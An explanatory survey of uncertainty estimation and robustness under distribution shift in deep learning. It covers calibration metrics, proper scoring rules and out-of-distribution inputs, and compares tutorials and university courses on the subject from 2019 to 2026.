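# Tutorials on uncertainty estimation and robustness under distribution shift in deep learning

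## What does it mean for a neural network to know when it does not know?

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning means giving each of a neural network's predictions a number that shows how far to trust it. A network is robust under distribution shift if its predictions and these numbers stay reliable when the data in use differ from the training data. Since about 2019, a small group of tutorials and university courses has taught the two topics together. *Practical Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, by Tran, Lakshminarayanan and Snoek, is the best known. It was given at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2020 and started from the complaint that deep networks give poor warning of their own failures. Networks tend to predict with high confidence even when they are wrong, which is dangerous in a hospital or a self-driving car. The tutorials teach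 how to measure this problem and what might reduce it, mostly averaging the predictions of several networks or making a single network less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

A neural network is said to "know when it does not know" if its stated confidence drops when its answers get worse. Hauberg says in *Bayesian deep learning*, his August 2026 lectures at the Technical University of Denmark, that the uncertainty has to be reliable even when the prediction fails, because otherwise it misleads people and does direct harm. This is difficult because networks often fail on the cases least like their training data.

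### From scores to confidence

Most of the teaching uses classifiers, networks that sort an input into one of K classes. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for class k. The results each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and a photograph gets the scores 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, their sum is 23.8, and the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network's answer is "cat", and the probability it assigns to that answer, called its confidence, is 0.844.

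Doubling all three scores leaves the answer the same but raises the confidence to 0.98. So confidence depends on the overall scale of the scores, which is a by-product of training, and nothing in the formula ties confidence to how often the network is right. Softmax also has no option for "none of these", so if this network is shown a lorry, it still divides all the probability among cat, dog and horse.

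### Calibration

Whether the output deserves to be read as a probability is a matter of counting. In their slides Tran and colleagues ask about a weather model: of all the days for which it predicted rain with 80% probability, on what fraction did it rain? If the answer is 80%, the model is perfectly calibrated. If it rained less often than that, the model is overconfident, and if it rained more often, underconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the same idea for classifiers as

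$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the network's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Out of a hundred predictions at confidence 0.8, about eighty should be right.

Calibration is a property of a group of predictions. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single forecast probability of rain can match the outcome exactly only if it is 0 or 1, because on a given day it either rains or it doesn't.

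The accuracy of a network's predicted probabilities matters most when someone acts on them. One of the tutorial's slides considers a system that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic disease, and assigns a loss of 10 to calling a diseased patient healthy and 1 to calling a healthy patient diseased. If the probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 10p for the verdict "healthy" and 1 − p for "diseased", so "diseased" is the better verdict whenever p is above 1/11, or about 0.09. Suppose 15% of a group of patients are ill, but the network outputs 0.05 for each of them. They would all be classified as healthy, even though "diseased" would give a lower expected loss for the group. The slides also show a simpler rule called deferral. The clinic accepts the model's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise refers the case to a human, so an overconfident model refers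 too few cases.

### When the data change

The probability in Guo and colleagues' definition of calibration is taken over a population of cases, so a network that is well calibrated on one population may not be on another. Standard theory assumes that inputs x and labels y follow the same joint distribution p(x, y) in training and testing. Distribution shift is any departure from that assumption, and Tran and colleagues give three main examples.

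Under covariate shift, the inputs change but p(y|x), the relation between an input and its correct label, stays the same. For example, when a hospital buys a new mammography scanner, the images look different, but the correct breast-density labels don't change. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested breast-density classifiers on this change. A network that had learned the true relation for every possible image would stay calibrated, but a real network learns it only for images like its training examples, and its calibration usually gets worse as the images become less like them.

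Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. This can spoil the calibration even of a network whose probabilities were correct before the shift. Suppose 30% of patients at the training hospital have a disease, and the network correctly assigns a probability of 0.5 to a certain kind of X-ray. At a clinic where only 10% of patients have the disease, the correct probability for the same X-ray is about 0.21 by Bayes' rule, but the network still outputs 0.5.

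In the remaining case, the input belongs to a class that was not in the training data. For example, a classifier of genomic sequences may receive a sequence from a new class, or a user may ask a dialogue system for something outside its scope. High accuracy on the known classes does not help here, because every answer the network can give is wrong.

Several kinds of distribution shift usually occur together. The collections of retinal photographs that Roschewitz and colleagues used differ in equipment, in how common each grade of disease is and in where the patients live. Researchers also use the terms for shift differently. Tran and colleagues apply "out-of-distribution" to every kind of shift, while many experimenters reserve "OOD input" for something plainly unlike the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distinguish inputs by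 whether they have a correct label. A distorted photograph of a cat still has one, so one can score the prediction, but the usual scores don't apply to an input that belongs to none of the classes.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A network can have good reason to be unsure even on familiar data. Data uncertainty, which many papers call "aleatoric", comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. The tutorial's example is human disagreement about labels. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) published the full spread of human labels for each test image of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. If people split between "cat" and "dog" on a blurred picture, a good classifier should split its probability too, even after training on a thousand more pictures of the same quality. The classifiers that Peterson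 and colleagues examined showed human-like uncertainty only after the researchers trained them on the human label spreads.

Model (or "epistemic") uncertainty is uncertainty about which model fits the data. For example, many different straight lines can correctly separate two clusters of training points. These lines can classify points further from the clusters differently, and the training data provide no basis for choosing among them.

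Tran and colleagues describe model uncertainty as reducible, because it vanishes in the limit of infinite data, and data uncertainty as irreducible, because it persists. Their slides qualify both claims. Data uncertainty can fall if someone measures more about each case, as *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two uncertainties together, also points out. For example, a second photograph from another angle might settle whether an animal is a cat. Model uncertainty vanishes only if the data can distinguish between the candidate models.

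That last condition matters. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not noise remains however much data of the usual kind the system collects, but disappears after one observation of a different kind. In the proof's example, a hidden yes-or-no fact fully determines the answer, but no permitted observation bears on that fact, so the uncertainty stays at log 2, the same as for a fair coin. Similarly, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, more such photographs never settle whether the label refers to the animal or the meadow, but one photograph of a cow on a beach does. This is close to the standard case under distribution shift, because the shift brings the observations that were missing from training.

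Bickford Smith and colleagues object to the two-way split more broadly in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). They argue that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for at least half a dozen distinct mathematical quantities, then compared methods as if the quantities were the same. The distinction still seems a reasonable starting point for students because it explains why more data sometimes help and sometimes don't, but it is much less reliable as a measurement.

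### The expected calibration error

Checking calibration on real data takes some grouping, because confidence is a continuous number and hardly any two predictions share the same value. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into M bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

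$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin m. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) has an early version with ten bins, and Guo and colleagues made it their main measure for neural networks.

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, 60 at confidence 0.95 and 40 at confidence 0.65. It gets 51 of the first 60 right, an accuracy of 0.85, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It gets 26 of the other 40 right, an accuracy of 0.65, so the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

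The six-point error describes neither group. The network is well calibrated when it is moderately confident, but its confidence is ten points too high when it is very confident, which is when a clinic would be most inclined to let it act alone. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin and shows which bins have the largest gaps.

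### A calibrated model can be useless

Tran and colleagues show that a model can have a perfect ECE without distinguishing any case from any other. In their example, three of ten cases are positive, and the model outputs a probability of 0.3 for all ten. The predictions all fall in one bin, where the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.3, so the ECE is zero.

Meteorologists use the term climatology for a forecast that gives the historical average regardless of current conditions. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe climatological forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. In their view, a forecaster should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

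Two older scores do detect the fault, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. The constant model's Brier score is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. The constant model's log loss is −(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7), or about 0.61.

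The numbers are easier to interpret when compared with another model's. Suppose a second model outputs 0.9 for each of the three positive cases and 0.1 for each of the seven negative ones. It separates the cases perfectly, and its only fault is that it is slightly underconfident.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for every case | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 for positives, 0.1 for negatives | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

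On ECE alone the useless model wins.

The Brier score and log loss get the order right because both are proper scoring rules, scores that are best, on average, when the model reports the true probabilities. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the true chance of rain is q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on the forecast. The first is smallest at p = q, so exaggerating or hedging always increases the expected penalty. If a model forecasts the average of 0.3 on a day when the true chance is 0.9, the first term adds 0.36 to the expected penalty. ECE does not penalize this forecast if the errors in its bin cancel out.

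*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits any proper loss into a calibration error and a refinement error. The calibration error is the part that could be removed by relabelling the model's outputs, replacing each value with the true frequency of the outcome when the model gives that value. The refinement error is what remains. (The paper sums squared errors over both classes, which would double the Brier scores above.) Changing the timid model's outputs from 0.9 to 1 and from 0.1 to 0 reduces its loss from 0.01 to zero, so all of that loss was calibration error. The constant model has only one output, which is already the best constant, so relabelling cannot reduce its loss. All 0.21 is refinement error, which ECE does not measure.

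A disadvantage of proper scores is that they mix accuracy and calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) warns that a complex model can reach a low loss through high accuracy while its calibration stays poor, and that different proper scores can rank the same models differently. Log loss also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.001, the loss on that example is 6.9, and if it gives the label zero, the average loss is infinite. Lane worries about this when some of the labels are wrong. The Brier score for a prediction is never more than 1, but Ovadia and colleagues count its insensitivity to rare events as a drawback.

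Measuring accuracy alone would miss the problem. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. During one part of training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the same images got worse. The network was picking the right class more often but assigning worse probabilities to its picks. They explain that once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence.

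### The weaknesses of ECE

ECE is still the usual definition of calibration error in 2026, so its defects matter for almost every result in the field. Lane, who catalogues 82 calibration metrics, lists seven defects in ECE, including that a constant model can trivially get a perfect score.

Several problems with the expected calibration error (ECE) come from its bins. Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.6 to 0.8 and holds 50 predictions at 0.62, of which 39 are right, and 50 at 0.78, of which 31 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE, although each group is off by 0.16. The result also depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall, and a tiny change in one prediction's confidence can move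 it into another bin and make the ECE jump. Researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins by habit. This is reasonable, since Lane cites an experiment with 5,000 data points in which a systematic search for the best number arrived at 14.

Small samples distort ECE more, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy, and the absolute value turns every gap into a positive error. ECE therefore comes out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes this to noise in the estimated frequencies. If each of ten predictions in a bin has a 0.8 chance of being right, the average gap is about 0.10. With a thousand predictions, it is about 0.01. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the bias is worse for better calibrated models and grows as the sample shrinks. This makes well-calibrated models harder to compare. A one-point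 difference in ECE between two methods on a small medical test set may be due to chance.

Standard ECE uses only the highest probability for each input. If a network gives 0.6 to a harmless mole, 0.3 to a cyst and 0.1 to a melanoma, only the 0.6 enters the calculation, though a doctor may care far more about the 0.1. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) proposes binning the probabilities of every class separately, and using bins that each hold the same number of predictions so that none is nearly empty. But even the all-class version measures absolute gaps, so it gives little weight to large relative errors in small probabilities. If the model gives 0.001 and the true frequency is 0.01, the risk is ten times the predicted value, but the gap is only 0.009. The strictest notion of calibration requires the entire list of probabilities to be correct at once. Lane explains that binning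 can't test this in practice because nearly all of the bins would be empty.

Roschewitz and colleagues name the Brier score as an alternative to expected calibration error (ECE), since it needs no bins and accounts for every class. But it combines accuracy with calibration. It is sensible to report ECE, a proper score such as the Brier score, and the size of the test set, and to be suspicious of any claim that relies on ECE alone.

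### When there is no right answer

None of these measures works for an input that belongs to none of the known classes. There is no correct label, so accuracy has no meaning, and ECE, Brier score and log loss go with it. What remains is to look at the outputs themselves and ask if they are suitably hesitant. Tran and colleagues suggest two quantities. One is the confidence. The other is the entropy,

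$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes have equal shares. With ten classes the maximum is 2.30. A network that puts 0.99 on one class and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of only 0.08.

Their example is a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, that then receives photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The test is whether its confidence is higher on ordinary CIFAR-10 images than on the house numbers. Ovadia and colleagues compare histograms of confidence and entropy for the two sets. For inputs that do have labels, they add a plot closer to deferral, which shows how accurate the remaining predictions are after those below a confidence threshold are discarded.

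Entropy on the house numbers is informative only when compared with entropy on familiar images. Entropy is not a proper scoring rule, and a model that assigns probability 0.1 to each of the ten classes on every input would look ideal on the house numbers, though it would be just as unsure about a clear photograph of a horse. The choice of unfamiliar data also matters. House numbers look very different from animals and vehicles, so a network that passes this test may still fail on an animal species absent from its training data.

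High entropy also has two possible causes, an ambiguous input and model uncertainty, and the output of one network does not separate them. Suppose two networks both give cat and dog 0.5 each for a blurred photograph. Their average is also 0.5 each, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network's own prediction is uncertain, which points to an ambiguous picture. Suppose that for another image one network gives cat the full probability and the other gives it all to dog. The average and its entropy are the same as before, but the individual predictions are certain and disagree, which points to model uncertainty. A common measure subtracts the average of the individual entropies from the entropy of the average, which gives 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 for the blurred photograph and 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 for the other image. Bickford Smith and colleagues caution that this difference only estimates how much uncertainty further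 data would remove, and that the estimate can be badly wrong. Computing it also requires more than one network. Ordinary training yields a single setting of the weights and one prediction per input, which Tran and colleagues describe in their slides as "No model uncertainty".

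## Which tutorials and courses teach this, and how do they differ?

The courses cover the same problem but start with different material. At the NeurIPS tutorial, students see networks fail on distorted photographs before they learn any probability theory. At Oxford, they start by pricing bets on a coin, and distribution shift appears in the syllabus only as part of the last of fifteen topics. The recommended remedies also differ, usually in line with the lecturer's own research. Lakshminarayanan helped develop deep ensembles, Gal co-wrote the paper that made dropout a way of estimating uncertainty, and each features his own method prominently.

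### The NeurIPS tutorial and its later versions

Tran and colleagues' tutorial had a two-and-a-half-hour slot on the morning of 7 December 2020, Pacific time, and a fifty-minute question session two days later. They spoke to machine learning researchers, and their slides are for people who can already train a network.

Tran and colleagues open with ImageNet-C, a collection of ordinary photographs with blur, noise and other damage added at increasing strengths. Accuracy falls as the damage gets worse, so they ask whether the networks' confidence falls too. They then turn to applications. Some involve avoiding harm, such as when driving at night or past roadworks, while others use uncertainty to decide what to do next. In active learning, people label the examples for which the model's predictions are most uncertain, and chemists and battery engineers use a similar idea to choose their next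 experiment. Tran and colleagues cover calibration, proper scoring rules and the two kinds of uncertainty only after these applications.

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, and the second part teaches two ways to get more than one. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and updating this distribution on the training data gives the posterior. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Tran and colleagues devote a slide to the difficulties of the Bayesian approach and describe deep ensembles as consistently among the best methods, especially under shift. They also teach temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's raw scores by one fitted number, but warn that dataset shift is a problem for it.

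The last part is about scale. Tran and colleagues chart the quality of uncertainty and robustness against the number of parameters, from 0.1 million to 10 trillion. They sort recent research into two ways of improving that quality. One is to average over several predictions more efficiently, for instance by having ensemble members share most of their weights. The other is to build helpful assumptions into a network, for example that uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data.

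The tutorial covers all of this in one morning, which leaves little time for derivations. Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, gets two slides, while the Oxford course spends three topics on it and the mathematics it needs. The slides contain no exercises, but at the end the Google team releases two pieces of software. Uncertainty Baselines, a library of ready-made experiments, launched with 14 methods in 7 settings. Robustness Metrics contained ten out-of-distribution datasets and code to score a model on them. The team built Uncertainty Baselines with OATML, Gal's research group at Oxford, and merged that group's earlier benchmarks into it, so the two best-known strands of teaching share some code even though their lectures look very different.

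The same three lecturers, Lakshminarayanan, Tran and Snoek, gave a version for scientists at Berkeley Lab's school on deep learning, titled *Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*. Its abstract keeps most of the NeurIPS text but drops the promise of practical recommendations and the mention of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data). It describes something closer to a survey lecture, from the fundamentals to the newest methods. This version would suit a physicist who wants to know what methods exist, but the NeurIPS version is more useful to someone about to choose one.

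*Reliable Deep Learning with Edward2 & Uncertainty Baselines*, the 2021 follow-up by Tran and Nado, is for people who want to write the code. It refers the audience to the NeurIPS tutorial for background and covers the motivation in a few slides. Edward2 is a programming library that adds random variables to the usual building blocks of a network, so a programmer can replace an ordinary layer with one whose weights have a distribution. The rest of the tutorial is unusually frank about software engineering. It covers how to test code whose output is random, where to keep an experiment's settings, and why every experiment in Uncertainty Baselines is a separate script. The 2020 NeurIPS tutorial listed scale as an open challenge, but on one slide Tran and Nado report that large models are now the best available at both calibration and detecting OOD inputs.

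### Wilson's argument from averaging

On 13 July 2020, five months before the NeurIPS tutorial, Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University taught much of the same material at ICML, another large machine learning conference, but from a different starting point. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Model Construction* (Wilson, 2020) begins by asking whether to fit some data with a straight line, a cubic curve or a polynomial of degree 10,000. Wilson distinguishes flexibility from complexity, arguing that a model able to represent wild functions may still generalise well if it treats simple functions as more likely in advance. Many students have learned to distrust the degree-10,000 polynomial because it can fit anything.

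The first of the four parts teaches Bayesian modelling largely through questions to the audience. A coin with an unknown chance λ of landing tails comes up tails on its first flip. What is the probability of tails on the next? The value of λ that best fits the data is m/n, the number of tails divided by the number of flips, which here is 1/1. A student who trusts it must be certain of tails for ever after. The Bayesian answer averages over every possible λ, weighted by how plausible the data make it:

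$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda \mid \mathcal{D}] = \frac{m + a}{n + a + b}$$

The numbers a and b describe the belief before the first flip and act as counts of imaginary earlier tails and heads. If every λ was equally plausible at the start, a and b are both 1, and the answer is 2/3.

Wilson then shows that the improvement comes from averaging, since the single most probable λ under the same flat prior is still 1. Wilson treats averaging as the defining property of a Bayesian method. The difference disappears with plenty of data. After 600 tails in 1,000 flips, both methods give 0.60 to two decimal places. Neural networks are different, according to the abstract published by ICML, because the data typically leave many settings of the weights looking equally good, which is when averaging matters most.

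Another exercise shows how badly the search for a single best fit can go. Wilson asks students to fit a mixture of two bell curves to some data points by finding the parameters with the highest likelihood, just by looking at the equation. If they centre one curve exactly on a data point and shrink its width towards zero, the likelihood grows without limit, but the fitted curve is useless.

The second part covers Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, and their links with neural networks. It comes with GPyTorch, a software library from Wilson and colleagues that runs exact Gaussian processes on more than a million data points, up from an earlier limit of about 10,000. The third part covers practical approximations for neural networks, and the last returns to generalisation.

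Distribution shift appears in none of the four titles. Wilson's tutorial covers it near the end, using the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues to compare ways of averaging under shift. A student could therefore finish the tutorial understanding why to average, but with only a vague idea of what goes wrong when a hospital changes its scanner. Wilson and the NeurIPS lecturers also disagree about what a deep ensemble is. Tran and colleagues call Bayesian methods and ensembles "critically different mindsets", while Wilson presents the deep ensemble as a better approximation to Bayesian averaging than many methods called Bayesian. He then introduces MultiSWAG, his own extension of deep ensembles. He warns the audience that the tutorial reflects "my own biased experiences and expertise" and that a decent portion of it is his own work.

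### Betting games at Oxford

Yarin Gal's lectures at the 2019 Machine Learning Summer School, *Bayesian Deep Learning* (Gal, 2019), begin with examples in which a model's mistakes can hurt people. The first is a fictional start-up that claims 99% accuracy on its four patients and has two models for diagnosing eye disease from a photograph. Gal asks students which model they would want for their own diagnosis. The right answer is neither, because the system should reply "I don't know". The next example is a real fatal crash in 2016, in which an assisted-driving system failed to distinguish the white side of a trailer from a bright sky.

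Gal then shows about twenty lines of code before explaining any of it. The code trains a small network with dropout, which switches off units at random during training, and leaves dropout on when the network makes predictions. One hundred runs on the same input give slightly different answers. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is the estimate of uncertainty. He promises that over two days the students will understand why this makes sense. Showing the code first is a good choice because even students who leave early have a method to try.

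Gal starts with what it means to believe something to a degree. He offers a note that pays £1 if a coin lands heads. The student must name a price at which they would either buy or sell the note, and do the same for a note on tails. Suppose the student says 40p for heads and 50p for tails. Gal buys both notes for 90p, and one of them is certain to pay £1, so the student loses 10p however the coin lands. If the two prices had added up to more than £1, Gal would have sold the student both notes instead. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and Gal calls beliefs rational if nobody can make one against them. He aims to show that beliefs are rational in this sense exactly when they obey the laws of probability.

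The Dutch book argument justifies using probability for uncertainty, but it doesn't make the probabilities accurate. Someone who prices heads at 90p and tails at 10p for a fair coin is safe from a Dutch book but badly calibrated. Likewise, a network's beliefs can be consistent with one another, as the argument requires, and still not match the frequencies in a new hospital.

Gal covers unfamiliar data briefly. One slide describes a model trained on eye photographs from one group of patients and then applied to another group. Gal wants the model to give a prediction anyway and to flag that the image lies outside its training data. After training on labelled examples from the new group, the model should be less uncertain about that group's images.

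The University of Oxford's *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) is a full course on the same material, offered in the 2025–26 academic year. The betting games are its second topic. Bayesian modelling, regression and the split between data and model uncertainty follow, then several topics on approximating the posterior. Students don't learn why the dropout demonstration from the opening lecture works until the tenth topic. The last three topics cover applications, starting with active learning and an example on melanoma, then astronomy and medical benchmarks, and finally autonomous driving. The heading "How can we tell if our uncertainty estimates are sensible?" appears in topic 14, much later than in the NeurIPS tutorial, where the lecturers reach that question before the first coffee break. The only heading that names distribution shift is in the driving topic, which asks whether a vehicle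 can recognise a shift, recover from it and adapt.

The Oxford course is more demanding than any of the conference tutorials. Undergraduates need five earlier courses, including machine learning, probability and continuous mathematics, and the assessment covers both derivations and programming. The practicals use PyTorch, a neural network library. The reading list includes two volumes by Kevin Murphy, *Probabilistic Machine Learning: An Introduction* and its sequel *Advanced Topics*. Tran and colleagues cite an older textbook of his for the basics and thank him at the end of their slides. Deep ensembles don't appear in the 2025 syllabus, though they may come up in the lectures. Their absence is surprising, given how highly Tran and colleagues rated them five years earlier.

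### A course that begins by announcing failure

Søren Hauberg's two lectures of August 2026 use much of the same theory to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. He begins by saying that the leading machine learning methods were probabilistic and had a natural notion of uncertainty until neural networks came back into favour around 2012. In his account, these methods stopped working when researchers moved to neural networks, and people forgot about them. His plan for the day is to review Bayesian inference, apply it to neural networks, which he warns "will fail", and then discuss what went wrong.

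He also justifies probability differently from Gal, who uses bets. He measures how plausible an answer is with a number between 0 and 1, and requires rules that agree with ordinary logic when everything is certain and give the same result however one combines the evidence. These requirements lead to probability theory. He then builds a standard approximation to the posterior and shows that it works passably on small networks but terribly on larger ones.

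Most lecturers would move on to a better method at this point, but Hauberg works through possible causes of the failure. He considers whether training stopped slightly short of the best weights, but this turns out to make no useful difference. Part of the formula also breaks a mathematical condition, and repairing it is an important step, but the results are still poor. In the second lecture, he settles on a different cause. Many different settings of the weights give exactly the same function, yet the usual approximations treat some of those settings as likely and others as unlikely. He then presents a correction from his own group and shows good results on unfamiliar images, including for a network trained on one large photograph collection and tested on another. Even so, he tells students to be sceptical of salespeople in the field and says that his group does not currently recommend its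 own methods.

Wilson and Hauberg disagree about how well Bayesian methods work. In 2020 Wilson concluded that they often gave better results than ordinary training, without significant overhead. Six years later Hauberg concludes that "Bayesian methods give you what you want, but they don't work". They differ partly over terminology, because Wilson counts deep ensembles among the Bayesian successes. Hauberg's lectures are probably the better choice for a student who has time for only one, because they are more recent and show how a method that seems to work on a small example can fail on a large one. However, they are a poor guide to choosing a method for immediate practical use.

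Hauberg's lectures were part of DTU's *Ph. D. school on uncertainty in machine learning* (2026), a summer school on image analysis held from 10 to 14 August. Other speakers covered much of what Hauberg left out. According to DTU's *Summer school challenge* (2026), Lisa Koch's general introduction covered calibration and how to estimate a model's performance under shift without labels. Christian Igel taught conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The 2020 slides by Tran and colleagues and by Wilson don't include this method. Its standard guarantee assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the data used to set it up, so the guarantee can fail under shift.

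The exercises at the DTU school were a team competition with its own website and public code. Participants earned 3 European study credits if they attended every lecture, did all the exercises and presented a poster. The school also told them to read something by each speaker beforehand (*Practicalities*, 2026). This course probably prepares doctoral students for research better than the others here, mostly because its lecturers contradict one another. Christian Baumgartner, for example, planned to show that data uncertainty and model uncertainty are strongly entangled in practice, although several other courses teach the distinction as settled.

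### Borrowed slides and practical sessions

Some courses cover this material in a single lecture. Efstratios Gavves gave *Bayesian Deep Learning* (Gavves, 2019) at the University of Amsterdam in November 2019, as the tenth lecture of a general deep learning course. He begins by contrasting a single best value for each weight with a distribution over values. He says almost nothing about distribution shift and spends most of the lecture on dropout and Bayes by Backprop, a method that learns an average and a spread for every weight. He then lists objections to both, for instance that they treat weights as independent, which he calls clearly unrealistic.

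Bursuc's module *Towards deep learning for the real world*, part of the course Deep Learning Do It Yourself at the École Polytechnique near Paris, reuses the NeurIPS slides' definitions of uncertainty and shift, their damaged ImageNet photographs and many of their applications. It also walks students patiently through the code, which the original didn't do. Students run the same input twice through a small PyTorch network with dropout switched on and see the first output change from 0.536 to 0.613, which introduces the idea better than a formula would.

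Bursuc teaches that model uncertainty "disappears given enough data" and that nothing can reduce data uncertainty, but omits the qualifications that Tran and colleagues attach to both claims in the original. Gavves also leaves the first claim unqualified, though he notes that better features reduce data uncertainty.

In Germany, the research network Helmholtz AI offered a practical session of nearly five hours on 11 June 2024. Starke, Schmerler and colleagues planned to start with the traditional methods, dropout and deep ensembles, and then teach Bayesian networks and faster ensembles, with exercises in notebooks that mix text and runnable code. The team behind TorchUncertainty, a PyTorch library for this subject, helped them. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, a set of slides by Steinbach, Korten and colleagues (2024), covers dropout, calibration and ensembles in that order,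 and finishes by applying them to a network that outlines individual objects in an image.

Helmholtz AI's *Introduction to Uncertainty Quantification in ML* (2025) requires only Python, basic statistics and some experience of training a model in PyTorch, which makes it the easiest entry point for a working scientist. In the 2025 slides, Steinbach and colleagues moved regression, the prediction of quantities, ahead of classification. A half-day online version ran on 2 October 2025. Neither agenda has an item on distribution shift, which is an important omission for scientists because they often apply a model to new instruments or samples.

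Gianni Franchi, who also taught at the 2024 Helmholtz session, gave a longer tutorial at a French AI conference the following year. *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning* (Franchi, 2025) had two 90-minute blocks and a shorter one, and included a notebook that students could run in a browser. ICTP's *Advanced School on Uncertainty and Robustness of Deep Learning Models for Science* (2026), for more science-minded students, ran for nine days in July in Trieste and had 30 places. Its topics included Bayesian networks, simulation-based inference and the use of supercomputers.

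### Courses on language models

By 2025 the subject had spread to chatbots. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Shelmanov, Panov and colleagues, 2025) starts with hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce in fluent prose, rather than the damaged photographs used in earlier courses. Its first edition, at the ACL language-processing conference in Vienna, drew more than 300 people, according to ACL. The team taught a second edition in Singapore on 20 January 2026 and another at a European conference on information retrieval that spring. KDD's three-hour tutorial, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, covered similar material in Toronto on 3 August 2025.

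Shelmanov and colleagues spend their early lectures on why methods for classifiers may fall short when the output is text. A classifier has a fixed list of answers, but a language model can answer a question with "Paris" or "The capital is Paris", which mean the same thing but have different probabilities. The course then covers scores based on those probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and the confidence stated in the model's output. Later sessions cover the model's internal signals, calibration, images, and AI agents. The exercises use LM-Polygraph, an open-source toolkit. It includes more than a dozen methods according to the Singapore abstract, while Panov and colleagues count more than forty in their paper for the information-retrieval conference.

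None of the nine parts of the Singapore programme names distribution shift. This is understandable, because a model trained on much of the internet has no obvious boundary to its training data, and Tran and colleagues had already asked in 2020 how to think about out-of-distribution inputs once models handle a wide range of tasks. But distribution shift is still a problem, and students who learn about uncertainty only from these tutorials may never hear about it.

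The table sets out the main choices.

| Course | Year | First idea taught | Treatment of shift | Main remedy | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | 2020 | Networks fail on damaged images | Central throughout | Ensembles and built-in assumptions | Uncertainty Baselines, Robustness Metrics |
| Tran and Nado | 2021 | The same failure, briefly | Short reminder | Ensembles, large models | Edward2, Uncertainty Baselines |
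| Wilson | 2020 | Choosing between functions | Benchmark near the end | Bayesian averaging, including ensembles | GPyTorch |
| Gal | 2019 | A diagnosis that should be "I don't know" | Example of unfamiliar patients | Dropout during prediction | TensorFlow |
| University of Oxford | 2025–26 | When not to trust machine learning | Named in the last topic | Variational inference, dropout | PyTorch |
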